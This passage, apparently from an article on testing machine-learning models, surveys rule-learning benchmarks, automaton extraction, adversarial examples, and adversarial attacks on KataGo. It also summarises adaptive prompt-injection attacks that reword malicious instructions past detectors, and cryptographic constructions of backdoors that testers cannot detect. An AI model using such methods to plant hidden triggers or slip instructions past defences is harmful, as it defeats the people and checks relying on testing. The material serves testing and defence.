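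With images, o3 had the opposite problem. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but answered only 29.2% correctly. Some of its correct answers came with other rules, so the 10.8-point gap understates how often it stated the intended rule but answered incorrectly. The detailed grades show that it gave the intended rule with a correct grid for about 20% of the puzzles and with a wrong grid for nearly another 20%, so it was wrong about half the time when it stated the intended rule.

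Many of these failures probably came from misreading the image. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as the wrong grid size, in about 49% of o3's attempts with images. They also judged that the output grid, right or wrong, reflected the stated rule in more than 90% of cases in every setting. A model that applies the right rule to a misread grid still violates the specification, but better vision would help it more than better reasoning. Some failures were only formatting errors. Accepting grids with stray brackets or commas raised Claude's score on text, without Python, from 60.2% to 72.5%.

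Grading rules stated in words takes judgement. When four graders independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. That is good enough to compare a rate of 27% with one of 7%, but individual grades are open to dispute.

Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles. The overall rates hardly changed, but graders gave a model's rule the same grade in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Some of this variation may come from the graders. Even so, the results measure how often a model finds the intended rule overall, and do not show that it solves any particular puzzle the same way each time.

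Beger and colleagues tested directly whether a later model, GPT-5.2, relied on the colour numbers. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from ARC, the older and harder set on which ConceptARC is modelled. The puzzles were otherwise the same, but GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. A model that had learned rules about shapes and positions, and applied them consistently, should have scored about the same.

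### Keystones and "potemkin" understanding

Examiners rarely ask people to apply a concept to every possible case. A few questions are usually enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a question or two will expose it.

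They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept could answer entirely correctly. Let F be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, including the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if any interpretation in F that is right on all of S is right on every question about the concept, and no smaller part of S has this property. In software testing terms, F is a fault domain and a keystone is a complete test suite for it.

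Passing such an exam shows that a model understands the concept only if its possible misunderstandings also belong to F. If they don't, the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

The study asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as apparent understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined, generate new examples and edit existing ones. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then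 correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

These three rates are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task so that guessing would score 1. The unadjusted error rate was about 27.5%. The adjustment is reasonable for comparing a model with chance, but it makes classification look like the task with the most errors when it had the fewest.

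A definition may also be a poor keystone. Many textbooks define a Shakespearean sonnet, so a model can repeat the definition from its training data. People who can define a sonnet can't always write one in good iambic pentameter, so some failures at generating examples may reflect a lack of skill rather than a misunderstanding. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are not a guide to models of late 2026.

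In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) address both problems by testing newer models on rules they must infer from examples. They gave 400 ARC puzzles to five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, the model had to write the rule as a Python program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a starting one. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in their usual form, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. The puzzles are public, and some of the models had probably trained on them. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time.

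Because the stated rule was a program, the researchers could run it and compare its output with the model's other answers. When the program had solved all the puzzle's original examples, it agreed with the model's other answer 99.1% of the time if that answer was correct and 21.1% of the time if it was wrong. Most of the mistakes therefore did not come from following the stated rule, which would have given a different answer. Where the program did agree with a wrong answer, it may have been wrong about the new grids despite fitting the original ones.

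The programs were also more consistent than the model that wrote them. Beger, Yi and Mitchell chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, and retested it ten times with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Its programs had all passed, and none failed on up to 10,000 further grids from the same source. This suggests that when a rule can be written as a program, running the program is safer than continuing to ask the model.

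However, consistency did not make the programs general. Only about 3% of the models' programs were still correct on grids that varied much more widely than the examples, partly because the examples did not determine what the rule should be for such grids.

### Supplying the rule and lengthening the input

If models misapply rules only because they infer them badly, giving them the correct rule should solve the problem. Barman and colleagues tested this with addition by putting a complete procedure in the prompt: add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, and repeat with the remaining digits. The model had to record every step before giving the sum. Longer numbers require more steps, but no step is harder than the others.

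Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. The larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to zero. The procedure still helped Qwen3-32B with the 35-digit numbers, since it got only 26 of those sums right when it answered directly.

Even most of the correct sums did not come from the procedure. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote a zero for every digit of the result and then recorded an unnecessary step. These steps would have given 100,000, but its final answer was 96,460, which is correct. The model evidently had another way of adding, so a tester who looked only at the sums would have wrongly concluded that it was following the rule.

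Geometry problems showed the same pattern. Barman and colleagues supplied criteria for questions such as whether three points lie on a line, and checked the working behind each correct answer. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly but gave valid working for only 17.6%. The answers were all yes or no, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

In another experiment, the models had to find the rule themselves. One problem describes a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to turn this into the formula (a − b − c) × d, then use its formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B found a correct formula for 191 of 214 such problems. Of those 191, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the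 largest number in each problem had 13 digits. The formulas were also correct for the larger numbers, so the extra errors came from applying them.

Barman and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and none of the models had a calculator. All ten models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so these error rates don't apply to them. The experiments still show that a real model can have the right rule and misapply it, or get the right answer without using the rule.

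### Trying to refute a rule

A learner can also test its own rule before relying on it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them find it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected that the rule was "even numbers that go up by two" and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which also followed the rule. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was wrong. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. Those who more often tried sets that contradicted their guess tended to find the rule sooner.

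*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) adapts the game to language models, with categories of words in place of numbers. None of the 12 models came close to the best possible play. Models that often tried to refute their own hypotheses did better than those that looked for confirmation. Within games, too, attempts at refutation tended to go with progress towards the right rule, which suggests that the difference is not only due to abler models being better at both refuting hypotheses and finding rules. In the games they lost, models were more likely to propose rules about superficial features of the words than about their meanings.

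Testing examples that fit a hypothesis can reveal that it is too broad. If the rule were "even numbers that go up by two" and the player guessed "increasing numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 would refute the guess, because it fits the guess but not the rule. *Failing to Falsify* acknowledges this, but its hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's, so players are more likely to guess too narrowly. In either case, the useful tests are inputs on which the stated rule and a plausible rival give different answers. For example, 68 + 57 distinguishes plus from quus, while 12 + 10 does not.

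### Repeated tries

Models that rarely make mistakes on simple questions can still get some wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the wording or the objects.

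The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five models' average fell to about 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results do not show how often models fail on everyday questions. Their stricter score also combines reruns with variants, so it does not show which caused more of the drop.

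A simple calculation shows how quickly small error rates can add up. If a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on each try, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right ten times in a row is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it would make at least one mistake in almost one in five runs of ten answers. But the errors might not be independent. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model always gets 98 of them right and the other two wrong. Its average is still 98%, but 98% of the questions, not 82%, receive ten correct answers in a row.

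Most models fall somewhere in between, because some questions are harder for them than others. If a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i on each try, and the tries at each question are independent, the expected share of questions it answers correctly all ten times is the average of p_i^10. This is never lower than the tenth power of the average p_i, so for a model that averages 98%, the expected share is at least about 82%.

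Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer will almost always give the right answer if its mistakes are scattered at random. But if the model has misunderstood the question, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times, which will make that answer look reliable.

GPT-5.4's results in the PotARCin experiment show how far from independent the tries can be. It passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and on 188 in another. If its successes had been independent from run to run, it would have passed on about 87 puzzles both times. It passed on 146, so the difficulty of the puzzle clearly mattered. Chance also mattered, because about a fifth of the puzzles it passed in each run were ones it failed in the other, even though the totals were nearly identical.

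Different models also share some weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for intuitive judgements about images. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Two models that are each wrong on 2% of questions would both be wrong on only one question in 2,500 if their errors were independent. If they always gave the same wrong answers to the same questions, both would be wrong on one in 50, and comparing their answers would not reveal any of these mistakes.

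## Searching for inputs on which the rule fails

Instead of comparing answers, a tester can search directly for a counterexample, using the result of each test to decide what to try next.

Moore's combination lock shows how much directed search can help. Opening it can take a million tries because it does nothing until someone enters the whole six-digit code. If it clicked after each correct digit, a thief would need at most ten tries per digit, or 60 in all. Directed search works well when a model gives similar partial feedback, such as a score that moves slightly towards the wrong answer. The saboteur's adding machine gives none, because it adds every pair correctly except the sabotaged one. A tester who sees only its answers can do no better than try pairs one by one.

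One counterexample refutes the claim that the model is correct on every input, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input and checking the output. A failed search shows only that one method, with one budget, found no counterexample. Unlike a clean run of random tests, it doesn't bound the error rate, because the search doesn't draw its inputs from D.

### Exact learning with queries

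In some settings, a search for mistakes can lead all the way to the right rule. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a rule exactly by asking questions about it. The rule has to be one that a deterministic finite automaton can apply. This is a finite state machine, like the turnstile, that reads a word one letter at a time and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question:

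- Membership query: does the rule accept this word?
- Equivalence query: does this automaton match the rule on every word? If not, the teacher supplies a word on which they differ.

In the version in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the learner keeps a list of access words, which lead to different states, and a list of test words, which are endings that tell the states apart. Two words look alike to the learner if the rule gives them the same answer whichever test word follows. The algorithm has four steps:

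1. Start with the empty word as the only access word and the only test word.
2. Add each letter of the alphabet to each access word. If the result looks different from every access word, add it to the list. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Build an automaton with one state for each access word, and make an equivalence query. Stop if the teacher says yes.
4. Otherwise, use membership queries to find where the automaton goes wrong on the teacher's word. This gives a new access word and usually a new test word. Return to step 2.

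Suppose words consist of the letters a and b, and the rule accepts a word if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The rule rejects the empty word, the word a and the word b, so all three look alike to the learner. Its first automaton therefore has one state and rejects everything. The teacher replies with bbb, which the rule accepts.

The automaton goes wrong at the first b, after which it is in the same state as if it had read nothing. The rule accepts b followed by bb, but rejects bb alone, so the learner adds b as an access word and bb as a test word. The next automaton has two states and switches between them at every b. It still rejects everything, and the teacher can reply with bbb again. This time the mistake comes at the second b, because the automaton treats bb like the empty word, although adding another b to each gives different answers. The learner adds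 bb as an access word and b as a test word. Step 2 then finds that bbb is different again, which gives this table:

| Access word | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted with b added? | Accepted with bb added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | No | No |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| bb | No | Yes | No |
| bbb | Yes | No | No |

Adding an a to any access word leaves its row unchanged. Adding a b moves to the next row, or from the last row back to the first. The resulting automaton has four states, and the teacher confirms that it is correct. The learner found the correct rule for infinitely many words with three equivalence queries and fewer than 60 membership queries. In general, if the smallest correct automaton has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries.

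The teacher does the difficult part, which is answering equivalence queries. The first automaton classified every word with fewer than three b's correctly, and without an equivalence query the learner would have kept it. When the rule is inside a neural network, membership queries are easy because the tester can run the network, but nobody can answer the equivalence queries. A complete test suite could replace the teacher only if the network belonged to the suite's fault domain.

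### Extracting an automaton from a neural network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a partial substitute for the teacher. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state vector, after each symbol. Weiss and colleagues trained such networks to accept or reject strings, and used L* to build an automaton that imitated each network.

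To answer an equivalence query, their program makes a second, independent approximation of the network. It divides the possible state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a rough map of the network's behaviour. At first the whole space is a single region. The program then explores the map and the L* automaton side by side:

1. If the network and the automaton disagree on a string that the program reaches, it returns that string to L*.
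2. If two strings lead to the same region of the map but to different states of the automaton, the map and the automaton cannot both be right. The program finds an ending after which the automaton would accept one string and reject the other, and runs the network on both.
3. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either of these longer strings, the program returns that string to L*. If the automaton was right about both, the map was too coarse, so the program splits the region and starts exploring again.
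4. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the automaton.

The program checks each string on the network before returning it, so every string it returns shows a real disagreement. Agreement between the map and the automaton does not prove that either is equivalent to the network, since both can miss the same behaviour. In one experiment, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

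The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the rule that Weiss and colleagues had trained the network to follow. It also revealed that some networks with perfect test scores had not learned the intended rule.

One of these networks had learned to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training samples and all 2,000 test samples correctly, but the search found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which has an @ sign. Each string took no more than four seconds to find. The test samples came from the same source as the training samples. Half were valid addresses and half were invalid strings, and many of the invalid ones were made by altering valid addresses. A perfect score on 2,000 such samples means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate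 is at most about 0.15%, but only for strings from that source.

Random sampling did not find these errors in 400 seconds. A random string of letters, digits and symbols is almost never an email address, so a network and a crude automaton will both reject nearly all of them. The search had an advantage because it looked for strings on which its two approximations disagreed. On a task with nested parentheses, it found differences up to eight levels deep, while random sampling in the same time reached only two levels for one network and three for another.

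When the automaton and the network disagree, the automaton may be the one that is wrong. The network was right and the automaton wrong on four of the seven strings that the search found for the email network, so the tester still has to compare each string with the specification. The extraction also failed. The last automaton it produced before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training samples.

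Another network was trained to accept strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order and letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton for exactly this rule. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. The program searched for another 85 seconds and found that the network also accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

### Following the gradient

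Images give a searcher more to work with than strings do, because small changes to a pixel make small changes to a classifier's scores. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how every pixel affects the error at once. Let L(x) be the loss, a number that rises as the model's output on image x gets worse. The gradient of L lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. A common search repeats the step

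x ← x + α × sign(gradient of L at x),

which moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction increases the loss. After each step, the program pulls back any value that has moved more than a fixed distance ε from the original. It stops when the label changes or the budget runs out.

Faint noise can make a classifier label a sloth as a race car, even when random noise of the same strength has no effect, because the small changes it causes add up instead of cancelling out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each has the same small influence w on the classifier's score. If every number moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 150,528 × εw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically about √150,528 × εw, or 388 × εw. The directed noise is therefore about 388 times as effective.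 Real networks are more complicated, but they are vulnerable because many small effects add up in the same way.

Gradient search can fail even when counterexamples exist. It may reach a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a larger change would produce an error. A defence can also make the gradient useless without making the model more correct. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, so programs use the gradient to choose promising substitutions and then test them. With black-box access, a tester has to estimate the gradient from the model's scores or use a method that doesn't need one.

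### Training an opponent

In a game, one weak move may not matter, so the search has to find a sequence of moves that leads the model into a losing mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such sequences against KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and can capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely.

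The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the weights. The trained adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without lookahead. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs to be superhuman, the adversary still won 973 games out of 1,000.

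The winning strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, the adversary builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has made. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it still estimates a high chance of winning even after the ring can no longer be saved. This "cyclic" attack also beat several other leading Go programs.

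In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use the standard that a Go program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. This is more suitable than treating every loss as a violation, since even a very good player can lose. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the cyclic attack.

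KataGo's developer began defending against the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then lost all 400 games against a May 2023 version that used search. After further training against that version, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and tried two other defences. They alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Separately, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a transformer.

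| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, a new strategy | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
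| Transformer program | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same experiments. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won 4% at 4,096. But every defended program still often lost to some adversary, usually one that used a variant of the attack the program had trained against. The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does.

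The newest version in these experiments dates from May 2024, and work on KataGo's blind spots continued in 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a cautious strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory, which suggests ordinary good play with a head start. A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The method he described resembles the earlier attacks, but he gave no test results, so his claim is weak evidence about current versions.

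### Choosing a search budget

A search should use at least as many resources as a serious attacker would. Attacks in the Go experiments often took much less computing power than training their targets did. The gift attack took 6% as much, and the separately trained adversary took less than 5%. A tester who reports that a search failed should therefore say how many queries or how much computing power it used, and whether its success was still rising at the end.

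*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports this kind of measurement for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one model, successful attacks on the paper's defence needed a median of 19 rounds of optimization, compared with 11 for an older defence. A tester who stopped after ten rounds would have missed most of the successes against both. The medians are only a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes, because they leave out attacks that never succeeded and a round can mean different things for different attacks.

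A larger budget doesn't help much if the search is stuck. During the nine rounds of training, some versions of KataGo seemed unusually robust because the adversaries from those rounds did badly against them. The final adversary beat all of these versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. Running several searches from different starting points is therefore better than running one long search. Their gift attack came from restarting with an early, less specialized version of the original adversary. Testers can also plant a known error in a copy of the model and check that the search finds it within the budget.

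### Adapting the search to a defence

An attacker who knows about a defence will look for a way around it, so a tester should do the same. Tests with old attacks can be misleading. The original adversary won no games against one defended version of KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues trained it further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and raised its win rate to 92%. The new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

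*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection with a program that rewords malicious instructions until they get past the defence. If developers train a detector on those rewordings, the program repeats the search against the new detector. The paper argues that this is difficult for the defender because the attacker can always respond to the latest defence. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the information it used in its actions, rather than trying to recognize malicious text.

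### Retraining on the failures

When developers add the failures they find to the training data, they often fix those failures, but the model may learn an exception instead of the right rule. If a model that has learned quus instead of addition is shown that 68 + 57 is 125, it can make an exception for that pair and still answer 5 for 68 + 58. More examples rule out more of these exceptions, but how far a correction spreads to other inputs depends on the learner.

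Cyclic positions in Go vary in many ways, so a model has many ways to learn a wrong rule from them. A comment on *Beyond the Board* lists about ten of these differences, such as the size of the ring, whether the group inside it can survive, and whether there is another ring inside the first. Ten differences with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations. According to the comment, an adversary that has found one combination that works has little reason to look for others. A developer who trains a model on the adversary's games may therefore cover only a few of the combinations.

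Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defences over their nine rounds of training. Searches that look for variety could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for a diverse set of situations in which a game-playing program does badly, without training an opponent.

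The tester should keep some of the failures out of the training data, preferably whole types of failure rather than a random selection. If the retrained model still fails on those, it has learned to handle the failures it was trained on but not the general rule. If it passes, the tester should run a new search against the retrained model, with at least the budget of the original search, and repeat the ordinary tests in case the retraining has introduced new mistakes.

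## How deliberately inserted exceptions defeat predictors and testers

The mistakes that searches found in Go programs and email recognizers arose by accident during training. An adversary can also create exceptions deliberately. If he controls the sequence that a predictor has to continue, he can make every guess wrong. If he controls some of the training data, he can teach a model an exception along with the rule. If he trains the model for someone else, he can build in an exception and, in some cases, hide it from every practical test.

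### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

A computable predictor is a program that, given any finite string of 0s and 1s, returns a guess for the next bit. An adversary with a copy of the program can run it before each bit and make that bit the opposite of the guess. Legg (2006) states this as a lemma in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. For every computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence (one that a program can generate) on which p is wrong at every step, and the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

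To prove the lemma, let p(x) be the guess after the string x, and define the sequence one bit at a time:

- x₁ = 1 − p(empty string)
- x₂ = 1 − p(x₁)
- x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

Each bit is the opposite of the guess, so p is always wrong. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of p and a short loop that runs p, flips the answer and adds it to the string. If K stands for the length of the shortest program that does a job, then

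K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the loop, which is the same for every predictor.

For example, take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A majority predictor, which guesses whichever bit has been more common so far and guesses 0 when there is a tie, gets every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong. After an even number of bits there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. After an odd number the 1s are ahead by one, so it guesses 1 and the next bit is 0. Another predictor, which starts with 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, gets every bit of this sequence right. But it is always wrong on 0, 0, 0 and so on, where the majority predictor is always right.

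A predictor gains little by guessing at random. Legg explains that the adversary can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic for learning from evidence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as a conflict between two requirements: a universal predictor should eventually predict every computable pattern correctly, and it should itself be computable. No predictor can meet both. If a predictor is computable, then so is the sequence made by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns that sequence. A weighted average over all computable probability distributions would meet the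 first requirement, but no program can calculate it.

### What the lemma does not show

For every computable sequence, some predictor is always right, because it can contain the program that generates the sequence. The lemma therefore does not show that there is a computable sequence no predictor can predict. The adversary wins because he chooses the sequence after seeing the predictor.

For any number n, Legg describes a predictor that eventually learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, so the argument from inserted exceptions does not show that a predictor must fail on all but a few patterns. Legg's predictor runs all those programs in parallel, picks one whose output matches the bits so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. It has to be given the number of programs that produce output forever, because no single program can compute this number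 for every n.

This predictor is itself a little more than n bits long, and by the lemma it can't be much shorter. It learns every sequence that n bits can generate, so generating the sequence that defeats it takes more than n bits. But that sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must be at least about n − c bits long. A predictor therefore has to be more complicated to learn more complicated rules, even with unlimited data and computing time.

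Most importantly for a tester, the lemma allows a model that adds correctly. The adversary in the lemma chooses the specification s after seeing the model f, whereas a tester fixes s first. If the task is addition, the adversary cannot decide that 68 + 57 is 126 just because the model is about to answer 125. The lemma does rule out a learner that finds the right rule whatever it is, so every learner needs some inductive bias. An adversary who knows the bias and controls the rule can choose a rule that the learner will never find.

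### When a backdoor counts as undetectable

With a backdoor, the specification stays the same and the adversary changes the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company could build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company could then sell this knowledge to applicants.

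Their definition of a backdoor consists of two programs. The first trains a model and returns it with a secret key. The second takes the key and an input x, and returns a nearby input x′ to which the model gives the opposite answer. So the model behaves normally on almost all ordinary inputs, yet each has a neighbour that contains the trigger.

To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this model with one from an honest training procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

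|Pr[T accepts an honest model] − Pr[T accepts a backdoored model]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a key. A difference is negligible if it eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such fraction as n grows.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one, and white-box undetectable if this is true even of tests that can read all its weights. In both cases, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one on the distribution D, because otherwise measuring accuracy would be an efficient way to tell them apart. An average-case guarantee can therefore be valid even though someone with the key can make the model fail at will.

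The definition compares one model with another, not with the specification. An honest model may have many mistakes of its own, and a tester may find those without learning anything about the backdoor.

### A signature check inside the model

The first construction uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove that a message came from them. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes another key that anyone can use to check them. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

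Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an ordinary model. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the adversary decides the output. Otherwise the model returns the original model's output. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

They introduce the idea with a simpler check of whether the input matches a secret pattern of n bits. A given input matches by chance with probability 1/2^n. With n = 128, a tester making a billion random tries a second would need about 10^22 years to make as many tries as there are patterns. The check resembles Moore's combination lock with a longer code, and here too anyone who opens the box can read the code. Someone who collects enough altered inputs might also work it out.

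The signature removes that weakness because the model contains only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to produce one. Even a tester who has read all the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing inputs that other people have altered to activate it does not help either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

However, this backdoor is undetectable only to testers with black-box access. A tester who reads the weights may well notice that the model is checking signatures. They would then know that something was wrong but could not produce a counterexample to demonstrate it.

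The construction works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. A client who retrained such a network would probably notice that the weights never changed, which would be a good reason for suspicion but would not reveal the trigger.

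### Tampering with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can see everything in the finished model. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, with one layer between input and output. The trainer picks the weights of that layer at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The network answers with the sign of

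Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights, gᵢ · x is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and bᵢ is a random shift.

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, whose points form a round cloud in many dimensions. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution called Gaussian pancakes, whose points look like the same cloud along almost every direction but lie in thin parallel layers along one secret direction.

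The secret direction gives the adversary a key k for which every gᵢ · k is very close to 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 or another such half-integer. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, and

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ.

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. This might fail only for inputs where the sum was already almost zero.

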